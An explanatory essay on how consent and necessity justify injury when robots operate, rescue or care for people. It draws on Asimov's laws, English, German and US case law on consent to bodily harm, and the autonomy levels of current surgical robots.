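# Consent, necessity and justified injury by robots in surgery, rescue and care

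## Why a ban on injuring people fails in surgery, rescue and care

Surgeons cut people open, paramedics break ribs during chest compressions, physiotherapists stretch stiff joints until they hurt, and carers sometimes hold a confused person still. These acts all injure someone, but they can be permissible. The main legal and ethical justifications are consent, the agreement of the person who bears the injury, and necessity, which covers an act that averts a greater harm when no less harmful means will do. Both developed for people, who can question a patient and explain their actions afterwards. Engineers now have to work out how these justifications apply to machines that cut, pull, lift and hold people.

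The best-known rule for robots makes no exception for consent or necessity. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and also forbids it to let them come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov wanted material for plots, but Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, found the laws current enough among working roboticists to deserve analysis as if they were an engineering design.

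### The First Law in the operating theatre

Suppose a patient has a burst appendix, no human surgeon is within reach, and a robot is able to operate. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, so the robot breaks the law whether or not it cuts. Asimov ranked his three laws but not the two parts of the First, so the law doesn't settle whether the robot should operate. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, repeats a version of the example from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in which the robot cannot make the first incision of a life-saving operation. Goodall adds that a literal First Law would forbid a driverless car to brake hard even to avoid a collision, because hard braking gives the passengers whiplash.

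A patient's request does not allow one of Asimov's robots to injure them, because the robot treats the request as an order, and the First Law overrides orders. The plot summary in Writing Atlas' *The Bicentennial Man* describes a scene in which Asimov's robot surgeon refuses to perform a damaging operation that its patient has requested, because it takes the patient for a human being.

Asimov also tried dropping half of the law, the duty to prevent harm. In a story that Clarke discusses, robots keep "rescuing" people whose work exposes them to short and fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots without that duty. Such a robot could let a heavy weight fall towards someone, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and would then be free not to catch it. Dropping the duty would not help a surgical patient, because the ban on injury would still stop the robot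 from cutting, and letting the patient die would no longer break the law.

For the hardest life-and-death questions, Clarke mentions a blunter solution: keeping robots out of the operating theatre. The physicians Spillman and Sade (2014) argue instead, in *I, Robotic Surgeon*, that a surgical robot's autonomy lies with the surgeon who operates it, so the First Law becomes the doctor's ordinary duty not to cause harm intentionally. That suits a machine under a surgeon's direct control, but it only moves the difficulty to the surgeon, who cuts on purpose. It also gives no guidance for a robot that has to act in the seconds before a collision.

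### Three cases

A better rule has to cover at least three situations. A surgical robot makes a planned incision in a patient who agreed to the operation the week before. A robot in the street drags a pedestrian out of the path of a vehicle and dislocates her shoulder. A care robot is washing a man with dementia, who pushes it away and cries out, and the robot can finish only by holding his arm.

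| Case | Who agreed | Who could have agreed | Is the injury a means or a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned incision | The patient, in advance | The patient | The cut is a means, because the surgeon reaches the organ through it. Soreness afterwards is a side effect. |
| The pedestrian | Nobody | The pedestrian, with a few more seconds | The dislocated shoulder is a side effect. The rescue would have worked just as well without it. |
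| The man who resists washing | Nobody, and he objects | Not the man himself, if he lacks capacity for this decision | The painful hold is a means. Bruises and fear are side effects. |

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The man may have the capacity to choose his lunch but not to decide whether to wash, so a diagnosis of dementia does not establish whether he can make a given decision.

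In Asimov's first robot story, the robot nursemaid Robbie snatches the girl Gloria out of a tractor's path without slowing down, which knocks the breath out of her. Clarke explains that Robbie judged a moment's breathlessness less harmful than a collision. So Asimov's robots weighed injuries against each other from the start, although the wording of the First Law doesn't provide for this.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, offer a wording based on the distinction in the table's last column: a robot may not *intend* to injure a human being. A robot that dislocates a shoulder by accident would not break this rule, but a robot surgeon still would, because it intends to cut. The rule also requires an account of what it means for a robot to intend something, which Génova and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

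### Injuries, wrongs and rules

An *injury* is physical damage or pain caused to a person's body, whether or not it is wrongful. A surgical incision is an injury even when the operation goes perfectly. A person suffers *harm on balance* when an act leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it. A dentist who drills a child's decayed tooth injures the child but does no harm on balance.

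A *wrong* is a breach of what one person owes another, and it can occur without harm. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?* (2018), gives the example of someone who secretly looks into your diary and never uses what is in it. His example of a harm without a wrong is a boxer who loses a tooth to an ordinary punch. Lin treats "injury" and "harm" as near synonyms, but the distinction matters here because the First Law uses "injure" in one half and "harm" in the other, and surgery can involve one without the other.

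A *justification* makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible, as a patient's consent does for a surgeon's incision. An *excuse* is a reason not to blame someone for an act that is still wrong. A surgeon who operates on the wrong patient because somebody else swapped two wristbands has an excuse, but a nurse who knows about the swap should still stop the operation. Nobody has reason to stop an operation that is justified.

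Deontic logic is the logic of obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P). An *obligation* is something one must do (stop the bleeding), a *prohibition* is something one must not do (remove the healthy kidney), and a *permission* is something one may do (close the wound with staples). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a typical conflict as an obligation that p together with a permission for not-p if q holds. In surgery, the obligation is to leave people uncut, and the permission is to cut a person if she has agreed.

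An *exception* is a condition under which a prohibition does not apply, while a *violation* is an act that breaks a prohibition that does apply. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, programmed both into a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a green sign lifts the ban. If the cube enters the centre without that permission, the robot has committed a violation and acquires a new duty to push the cube out to the nearest legal cell.

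The ban on the centre cell is a *defeasible rule*, meaning that its conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule opposes it. "Do not cut people" can be defeasible in the same way, with a stronger rule that allows cutting patients who have agreed to it. A formal logic can then determine which rule prevails. Programmers can add further exceptions without rewriting the ban, but they have to think of each one. Goodall calls adding rules case by case somewhat futile, since vehicles keep meeting situations that nobody foresaw. The same worry applies to robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in plain language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws among its manual constitutions. An exception for surgery does not cover the man who resists washing, so the designer needs a general account of which injuries deserve an exception.

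### Calo and Lin on repairing the rule

Two candidates for such an account come from a panel of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. In October 2018 Gizmodo asked them whether a robot built for sadomasochistic sex would break the First Law.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, answered that a lawyer would separate a violation "on its face" from one that ultimately requires a remedy. The law defines battery as unwanted physical touching that is harmful or offensive, and a punch in a boxing match clearly looks like battery. The punch injures the opponent, but Calo argued that no court would find battery because the opponent expected and consented to blows by stepping into the ring.

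Lin, who was on the same panel, replied that only a naive understanding of harm makes every act that hurts a person a breach of the First Law, and that net harm is often the more important meaning. He gave the example of a child at the dentist, for whom the long-term benefits far outweigh the pain of the drill. On this reading, the First Law needs no exception for dentistry, because drilling the tooth does no net harm.

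Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, accepted neither move. He noted that some philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes, deny that anything done with a person's consent can injure that person. Sorell found it more natural to say that the person is still injured, and that a robot that inflicts the injury on command cannot also obey Asimov's laws. His reading of the text is hard to fault, and Calo and Lin are best understood as proposing a different law.

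Calo and Lin propose two different laws. In Calo's boxing example, whether a robot may injure someone depends entirely on what the person agreed to, while in Lin's dental example it depends entirely on the sum of outcomes. The difference is easy to miss because each also borrowed from the other's reasoning. Calo mentioned the robot's ultimate purpose, and he defended his distinction by pointing out that without it a robot could not drag an injured person from a burning building, since being moved is painful. But a person unconscious in a fire has agreed to nothing, so consent cannot justify that rescue. Lin held that a robot that carried on despite protests, and without good reason, would wrong the person by violating their autonomy or wishes.

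A robot also needs different information to follow each law. To apply the net-harm version, it has to predict the effects of its act and then value them, which Génova and colleagues treat as separate difficulties. Prediction is hard partly because the robot's own later actions will change the future it is trying to foresee. Valuation requires a common scale. In their example, a child-care robot must compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and both with the child's health and education. Programmers typically combine these using rather arbitrary coefficients. A robot that relies on consent can avoid most of these calculations, but it has to establish what the person agreed to and whether they were able to agree. This is manageable in a hospital where the patient has signed a form, but close to impossible on a road when a car is approaching.

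### The patient who refuses

The two repairs, a consent test and a net-harm test, give the same result as long as people agree to what is good for them. They differ when a patient refuses an operation that she understands would very probably save her life. The consent test forbids the robot to operate, while the net-harm test permits it because she would be better off. Under the net-harm test, the First Law's inaction clause would then require the robot to operate, because leaving her alone would allow her to come to harm.

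The two ways of repairing the ban also disagree about living kidney donation, but in the opposite direction. The donor agrees to lose a healthy organ and is physically worse off afterwards. A rule based on consent would allow the operation, while a rule that weighs only the benefits and harms to the donor's own bodily health would forbid it.

A defender of the net-harm test can reply that overriding a refusal is a harm that belongs in the sum. This reply works when the medical benefit is small, but saving the patient's life probably outweighs the harm of overriding her refusal, so the robot would still operate. The defender could give refusal so much weight that no benefit ever exceeded it, but the test would then be equivalent to the consent rule. Asimov seems to have seen where an unrestricted sum leads. Clarke quotes a character in Asimov's novels who cynically restates the First Law to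 let a robot hurt a person whenever it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's "ultimate good".

Sorell had already raised this problem for care robots in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (2017). An older person can rationally prefer the risk of a fall to a life of heavy monitoring, but a robot that lets its user set off on a steep walk breaks the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction. Sorell argues that competent adults should have this freedom as long as only minor injury results. English law goes much further. In *St. George's Healthcare N.H.S. Trust v. S* (1998), a woman with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had refused a Caesarean section although her own life and the unborn child's were at risk. A judge ruled that her consent was not needed, and doctors operated. The Court of Appeal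 held that the operation was a trespass.

Consent cannot be the whole account either, since requiring it would leave the pedestrian in the road. And not every refusal is binding, as the one in *St. George's* was. UK Human Rights Blog's *Judge orders that patient be operated on against her will* (2010) reports the case of a woman with learning disabilities who, like the woman in *St. George's*, objected to surgery she needed to survive. The head of the Family Division of the High Court ordered that she undergo it by force, under sedation. The judge could decide on her behalf because she lacked the capacity to decide about the operation herself, whereas the woman in *St. George's* had that capacity and was entitled to refuse.

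## Consent: when agreement makes an injury lawful

A refusal like the one in *St. George's* binds the surgeon, but a patient's agreement is not enough on its own to make surgery lawful. English criminal law lets people consent to ordinary touching, but once an injury is more than trifling, consent is a defence only if the injury happens during an activity that the courts or Parliament already accept. Surgery is one of those activities, so a surgeon can rely on the patient's consent.

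### From a touch to a wound

Any touching of another person, however slight, can be a battery unless that person consents. The courts also make a general exception for everyday contact, such as jostling in a supermarket. A carer who takes a willing resident by the elbow therefore commits no offence. The position changes as the injury becomes more serious.

| Injury | Meaning in English law | Example | Effect of consent |
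|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a trifling one | Contact with no more than passing discomfort | A hand under the elbow | Makes the contact lawful |
| Actual bodily harm | Hurt that interferes with health or comfort and is more than transient or trifling | A badly bruised arm | A defence only within an accepted activity |
| Wound | A break through the whole skin | A surgical incision | A defence only within an accepted activity |
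| Grievous bodily harm | Really serious harm | An amputation | A defence only within an accepted activity |
| Death | | | Never a defence |

The rule for the middle rows comes from *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980* (1981), a case about a fist fight. Two youths, aged 18 and 17, argued in the street and agreed to fight, and the younger ended up with a bleeding nose and a bruised face. The trial judge told the jury that an agreed fight with reasonable force might be lawful, and they acquitted. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal whether consent could be a defence to such a fight, and the judges answered no. They reasoned that consent ordinarily means there is no assault, but that the public has an interest in stopping people from inflicting actual bodily harm on one another "for no good reason". They added that they did not mean to cast doubt on the legality of activities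 such as properly conducted sports and "reasonable surgical interference".

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed the rule in *R v Brown* (1993) by three votes to two. A group of men had injured willing partners, none permanently, during sadomasochistic sex. Lord Templeman, in the majority, held that earlier judges had accepted consent as a defence only during some lawful activities, such as surgery, tattooing and boxing. He said that adding another was a question of policy and public interest, and he refused to add sadomasochistic sex.

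The rule still applies. In *Martin Hobday v R* (2025), a 17-year-old had begun to carve a man's initial into her own buttock with a Stanley blade and asked him to finish it, which he did. The Court of Appeal accepted that her consent was valid but upheld his conviction for causing actual bodily harm. The judges saw no good reason to let people cut the skin of the young and vulnerable outside medical intervention.

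Calo's boxing example therefore needs a qualification, because he was describing battery as a ground for a civil remedy. Lord Templeman quoted an 1882 prize-fighting case in which one judge held that a fighter can give up his own civil claim but cannot waive the public's interest in a prosecution. An English boxer escapes prosecution because organised boxing is an accepted activity. If two people agreed to exchange the same blows in a car park, their agreement would not be a defence.

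### The ear, the nipple and the tongue

In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a judge's pre-trial ruling that consent was no defence for a Wolverhampton tattooist and body piercer who also offered what he called body modification. In 2012 he split one customer's tongue with a scalpel and removed another customer's nipple. In 2015 he cut off a man's left ear. He used no anaesthetic. The man who lost his ear had signed a form that described the tattooist as a "qualified modification artist". Prosecutors charged the tattooist with wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm, and accepted that all three customers had agreed, or at least that they could not prove otherwise.

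Two consultants gave evidence that neither side disputed. John Murphy, an ear, nose and throat specialist, explained that removing the visible ear causes some hearing loss, can close the ear canal and risks damaging the facial nerve. It also makes it hard to wear spectacles or a hearing aid. Nigel Mercer, a plastic surgeon, thought the tattooist had cut the ear off quite cleanly but had not stitched the wound to a plastic surgeon's standard. He said that plastic surgeons do not remove ears or nipples for looks alone, and that no reputable surgeon would split a tongue for any purpose. The tongue bleeds heavily and can swell, infection is a constant risk, and the split impairs speech and eating.

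Mercer also described safeguards that the tattooist's customers did not have. A cosmetic surgeon meets the patient at least twice before operating, and the patient then has a two-week cooling-off period. The surgeon also watches for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, which can leave a patient unable to decide rationally about surgery.

The tattooist's barrister argued that the procedures were a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, and that the customers' autonomy was a good reason to permit them. The judges rejected the analogy. In their view, the tattooist had carried out medical procedures "for no medical reason", without the training and regulation that protect patients. They thought it likely that some people who ask for such procedures are mentally ill and that many are vulnerable. They accepted that the customer could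 lawfully have cut off his own ear, but held that one person's autonomy "does not extend to involving another in what would otherwise be a crime".

The court also doubted that judges should create new categories. It described the existing ones as ad hoc and found no test that fits them all, although most either bring some social benefit or cover conduct that would seem unreasonable to punish. Creating a new category requires a policy judgement on which people may strongly disagree, and a criminal trial is a poor place to investigate it. The court left such changes to Parliament, except perhaps where a new activity closely resembles an accepted one. It added that even the two dissenting judges in *Brown* would not have accepted consent as a defence to really serious harm.

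### Why surgeons commit no crime

Many operations cause really serious harm in this sense. Lord Mustill, one of the dissenters in *Brown*, argued that consent alone cannot explain why they are lawful. Surgeons do things that would be very serious crimes if anyone else did them. They need the patient's actual consent, or the substitute that the law supplies in an emergency, but much of what they do is far more serious than the harm to which consent can be a defence. Mustill concluded that "proper medical treatment" is "in a category of its own", with consent as a condition of belonging to it.

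Mustill did not define "proper", but the reasoning in *BM* explains much of what it means. For an operation to fall within what lawyers call the *medical exception*, it needs the patient's consent (or one of the grounds for treating people who cannot give it), a proper purpose, and a suitably qualified practitioner working under professional regulation. The tattooist in *BM* met only the consent requirement. The forced Caesarean in *St. George's* was a trespass because the patient had not consented, even though it had a medical purpose and was performed by qualified doctors.

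The purpose condition is the vaguest. The barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn point out in *Medical Treatment* that purely cosmetic surgery has no therapeutic purpose and is hard to defend as a public benefit, yet seems always to have been lawful if the patient has capacity and consents. Views about proper purposes also change. In the 1950s Lord Denning argued that a doctor who sterilised a man merely so that he could have sex without the risk of children acted unlawfully, even if the man consented. His two colleagues in the Court of Appeal declined to endorse his view, and vasectomy is now routine. Living kidney donation has no physical benefit for the donor, and in England the Human Tissue Authority runs a separate system for approving it.

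For surgical robots, the condition about the practitioner may matter most. The judges in *BM* held that a defence of consent could not depend on the quality of the tattooist's work. By the same reasoning, those deploying a robot could not rely on the patient's consent merely because the machine cuts more accurately than any surgeon. They would also have to bring the robot within the system of qualification and regulation, for example by putting it under a surgeon's control. Lawmakers can widen that system. In December 2024 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, also began to regulate physician associates and anaesthesia associates, and it updated its guidance *Decision making and consent* (2020) at the same time.

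### What makes consent valid

The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) defines valid consent as voluntary agreement by an appropriately informed person who has the capacity to make the decision. In *Hobday*, the Court of Appeal adopted much the same conditions for the criminal law and required the prosecution to prove that there was no valid consent.

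Capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the ability to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate the decision. Blinking an eye can be enough to communicate. An inability to do any of these things amounts to incapacity only if it results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Clinicians must presume capacity until someone establishes the opposite. An unwise choice does not prove incapacity, but a false belief about the facts can be evidence of it. The Department of Health gives the example of a patient who denies that his foot is gangrenous when it plainly is. Pain, panic, fatigue and medication can also temporarily remove capacity, so staff should never give routine pre-operative drugs before asking for consent.

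Consent must also be voluntary. Relatives can pressure a person as easily as doctors can, so the Department of Health advises practitioners to see the person alone if they suspect pressure. Threatening to withdraw privileges from a prisoner who refuses treatment may well invalidate any consent that follows, but reassuring someone or pointing out the benefits of treatment does not.

For consent to be valid, the patient must understand the nature and purpose of the procedure. If the doctor misrepresents either, the consent is invalid and the operation may be a battery. If the patient understands both but the doctor leaves out a risk, the consent is still a defence to battery, though the doctor may be liable in negligence if the patient comes to harm.

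*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) set the modern standard for disclosing risks. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and faced a risk of about 9–10% that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her. The obstetrician routinely withheld this risk because most diabetic women who knew of it would ask for a Caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders became stuck, and he was severely injured.

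In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords had largely left disclosure to the medical profession. A doctor who kept quiet about a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. English courts had since moved away from that test in practice, and the Supreme Court now abandoned it openly. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

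The court declined to reduce materiality to a percentage, because the significance of a risk also depends on its effect on the patient's life and the available alternatives. A slight risk of permanent hoarseness may be material to a singer but not to someone else. The judges also expected doctors to have a dialogue with patients, and held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. A designer therefore cannot meet the requirement with a fixed list of warnings and a box to tick. The same test applies to what a patient must be told about a robot's autonomy.

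A doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not know. The court also let doctors withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but warned them not to use this exception to steer a patient away from a choice the doctor dislikes.

Valid consent covers only what the patient agreed to. Lord Mustill distinguished agreeing to an injury from agreeing to an activity that carries a risk of injury, and a surgical patient normally does both. She agrees to the incision, which is certain, and to a risk of nerve damage. If the surgeon discovers another problem while she is unconscious, the Department of Health accepts that an extra procedure may be justified where waiting would be unreasonable, for instance because her life is in danger. Convenience alone does not justify the procedure, and the surgeon must respect her decision if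 she ruled it out beforehand.

Consent generally lasts until the patient withdraws it. A patient who agreed to an incision last week need not repeat the consent discussion on the morning of the operation, although staff should check that she still agrees. If her condition has changed significantly or new risks have been found, they may need to repeat the discussion in full.

### When the patient says stop

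A person with capacity may withdraw consent at any time, including during a procedure. The Department of Health advises the practitioner to stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong and explain the consequences of not finishing. An apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and the patient may agree to continue after some reassurance. If stopping would endanger the patient's life, the practitioner "may be entitled to continue until that risk no longer applies".

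Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent* gives similar guidance for Ireland, saying that clinicians should stop as soon as it is safe, then explain the consequences without implying coercion. It calls for the same respect for patients who lack capacity and want a procedure to end because it hurts.

In *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, summarised by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex, an English judge considered whether a patient had withdrawn her consent during a procedure. Mrs Connolly had agreed to an angiogram, an examination of the heart's arteries through a thin tube. The doctors first inserted the tube through her right arm, which went into a painful spasm, and later through her groin. During the procedure they found a life-threatening blockage and went on to treat it. She sued, claiming that she had told them to stop before they used the groin. The judge dismissed the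 claim. He found that she had not shown that she withdrew her consent, or that she had the capacity to do so after painkillers and sedation. He also held that continuing was reasonable once the emergency arose, because stopping would have killed her.

It is unclear whether a surgeon may continue when a patient with full capacity withdraws consent during an operation and stopping would endanger her. She could have refused even a life-saving operation beforehand, so it would be odd if she lost that right once it began. *Connolly* does not settle the point, because the judge found that neither capacity nor withdrawal had been proven, and the Department of Health says only that a practitioner "may" be entitled to continue. The safest reading is that the surgeon may close an open artery but may not treat the danger as permission to finish the original operation.

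A robot that froze at the word "stop" could do more damage than one that carried on for another minute. It needs safe stopping points, and someone has to work out whether the patient is objecting or only in pain. A button in the patient's hand would solve only part of this, because a sedated patient may be unable to press it and one who presses it in panic may lack the capacity to withdraw consent. The men in *Brown* gave each partner a code word to use if the pain became excessive, but Lord Templeman said the value of this precaution depended on the circumstances and the personalities involved.

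### German and American law

German courts have treated every operation as a bodily injury since 1894, when the Reichsgericht, then the highest court, ruled on the case of a doctor who had amputated a seven-year-old girl's diseased foot against her father's wishes. Even a successful operation meets the definition of the offence, and consent makes it lawful. Many German scholars object that a doctor who heals a patient does not injure them, an argument that resembles Lin's net-harm reading of the First Law. The courts' view protects the patient's choice better, because otherwise a doctor who cured a patient against her will would not commit the offence. It also gives disclosure more force. A German doctor who conceals an important risk may have no valid consent and so may commit a crime, whereas in England the usual result is a civil claim for negligence.

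Under the German criminal code, consent makes an injury lawful unless the act offends "good morals" despite the consent. In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice held that sadomasochistic injuries do not offend good morals merely because of their sexual purpose, but do if they put the injured person in concrete danger of death. English judges start from the opposite position and look for a good reason to allow a consensual injury.

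Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, consent is a defence if the injury is not serious, or if it is a foreseeable hazard of a lawful sport or other lawful joint activity. A separate provision justifies surgery if it is a recognised form of treatment that the practitioner believes will promote the patient's health, and is given with consent or in an emergency. Serious injuries include those that create a substantial risk of death or cause serious, permanent disfigurement. The tattooist in *BM* would probably still have no defence, because losing an ear is a permanent disfigurement. Hobday might have one, since his cuts were superficial, unless the court found the 17-year-old too young to make a reasonable judgement.

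### Consent as a power to waive a right

Many philosophers, following Joseph Raz, describe consent as a *normative power*, an ability to change what people owe each other by an act intended to change it. Promising is another such power, though it creates a duty rather than removing one. Until she consents, a patient has a right that the surgeon not cut her, and the surgeon has a matching duty. Her consent waives that right for this surgeon and this operation, but everyone else still has a duty not to cut her.

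This account explains why consent is limited in scope, because the patient gives up only as much of her right as she means to. It also explains why her reasons need not be good ones, since the right is hers. Consent differs from an order, although Asimov's robots cannot tell the two apart. Consent permits the surgeon to operate but does not require it, and the Court of Appeal has held in *Burke v the General Medical Council* that a patient cannot demand a particular treatment. In deontic terms, consent creates a permission (P) and an order creates an obligation (O), so a robot's rules need to represent the two separately.

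Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, as Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold, or an act of communication, as Tom Dougherty argues. Suppose a patient decides to have an operation but tells nobody, and the surgeon operates anyway. On the first view, the surgeon acted recklessly but did not violate the patient's right, while on the second he did violate it. Whichever view is correct, designers have a practical reason to require communication, because a robot can observe only what the patient says and does.

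If consent is a power over one's own rights, *Brown* and *BM* need explaining. Soft paternalism, the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term for protecting people from choices that are not truly their own, explains them in part. Lord Templeman stressed the drink and drugs in *Brown* and the youth of the partners, and the judges in *BM* worried about mental illness. But the rule also applies to people who choose freely, including the 17-year-old whose consent the court in *Hobday* accepted. The court then overrides a genuine choice, either for the person's own good (hard paternalism) or for the sake of others, as when the judges in *BM* mentioned the cost to society of serious injuries.

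Lord Mustill objected that the majority in *Brown* had reversed the question. He asked whether the prosecution had shown sufficient reason to punish private conduct, and concluded that it had not. The list of accepted activities is also hard to defend. A professional boxer tries to win by injuring his opponent's brain badly enough to knock him out. Mustill thought no principle could explain why this is lawful, and concluded that society simply chooses to tolerate it.

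The judges in *Hobday* replied that the law is at least clear in most respects, and that letting judges revise it case by case would make it uncertain. Parliament had already endorsed part of the law in section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which rules out consent as a defence to actual bodily harm or worse inflicted for sexual gratification, except in some cases of sexually transmitted infection. Certainty is a good reason for judges not to change the list, but it does not show that the list contains the right activities.

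Charles Foster, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, asks why it is a crime to injure someone at their request if people may lawfully injure themselves. In *Hobday* the young woman cut the first two lines of the letter and the man cut the rest, and only his lines were criminal. Foster complains that the judges in *BM* glossed over this problem. He argues that *Brown* and *BM* really rest on human dignity, and suggests that a person who injures another offends both people's dignity, whereas someone who injures herself offends only her own.

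Foster concedes that more ordinary reasons, such as doubts about capacity or a risk to public health, justify the distinction in many cases. He prefers dignity because it covers all the cases, but a legal rule can rest on different reasons in different cases. His argument also works poorly for machines. A robot that cuts off a customer's ear has no dignity of its own to offend, so on his account its act would be less objectionable than the tattooist's. The court's concerns about vulnerable customers and missing safeguards would still apply fully to the robot.

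## Surgical robots: what is authorised, by whom and within what limits

The judges in *BM* cared about who did the cutting as well as whether the customer had agreed. Most robotic surgery raises no difficulty on the first point, because a qualified surgeon makes every cut through the machine. But a few robots cut by themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan, and in 2026 researchers let a robot that had learned from surgeons' movements burn through tissue in live rabbits. As a robot does more of the cutting by itself, the patient depends more on the person who approved the plan and on the robot's ability to follow it.

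### Who decides to cut

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 and placed each on a five-level autonomy scale. Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

| Level | What the robot does | Example | Who decides to injure |
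|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves the instruments as the surgeon moves the controls | da Vinci, used for many kinds of keyhole surgery | The surgeon, cut by cut |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water | The surgeon, who approves the action |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | The surgeon, who approves the plan and watches |
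| 4. High autonomy | Makes decisions throughout a procedure under supervision | None in the review | The robot, unless the surgeon steps in |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | None in the review | The robot |

Reviewers disagree about how autonomous some surgical robots are. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating-room technology, puts bone milling at level 4 because the robot itself removes the bone, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, avoids this disagreement by dividing autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. When a robot mills bone, its software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the result.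 The surgeon therefore makes the decision to injure when she selects the plan, even though the robot does the cutting.

The surgeon's approval protects the patient only if the surgeon has the time and information to reject a bad plan. Lee and colleagues note that today's Level 2 and Level 3 robots rely on such approval to control risk, but doubt it will be enough for more autonomous machines.

### What robots do to patients now

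Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robots in 2025. They control the camera and instruments from a console and remain responsible for the operation. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that in September 2026 Intuitive announced European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces through the controls. These instruments improve the robot as a tool, but the robot still makes no decisions. Medtronic's Hugo, another surgeon-operated system, reached American hospitals in 2026. Surgeons at the Cleveland Clinic used it to remove a patient's prostate, according to Clarke (2026) in *Hugo robot-assisted surgery system launches on US market*.

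Programmed cutting is also routine in some specialties. *Surgery 4.0* cites laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a fixed sequence. Radiosurgery machines likewise deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

In July 2025 Monogram Technologies announced the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The operation was part of a trial that, MedTech Dive reported, would cover 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* notes that a foot pedal operates the cutting, so although the robot guides the saw, a person still controls whether it cuts. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous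 version in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet (2025), which bought Monogram, expected to bring it to market by early 2027.

In 2017 a dental robot in Xi'an, China, fitted two implants in a woman's jaw while staff watched, and in 2024 the American company Perceptive announced that its robot had prepared a patient's tooth for a crown. The Dutch company Vitestro has built a robot that locates a vein with ultrasound and inserts a needle to draw blood. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a cataract robot from Horizon Surgical whose software identifies the tissues inside the eye and guides the robot's arms. An earlier version has been tested in a first human trial.

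Most of these machines work on bone, teeth or an eye, which clinicians can hold fairly still. Organs in the abdomen shift, bleed and vary between patients, so a plan made before surgery soon becomes inaccurate.

### Three experiments on soft tissue

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *SRT-H* at Johns Hopkins University with two linked AI models. A planner gives instructions in words, either for the next task or to correct a mistake, and a second model turns each instruction into movements. The team tested the system on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Each procedure had 17 tasks, including identifying, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. The robot completed all eight procedures without human intervention.

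The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, gave a missed clip as an example in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). A robot can retry a missed clip, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. The 17 tasks covered only the clipping and cutting stage of the operation, on tissue that could not bleed. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% (one-sided 95% confidence limit).

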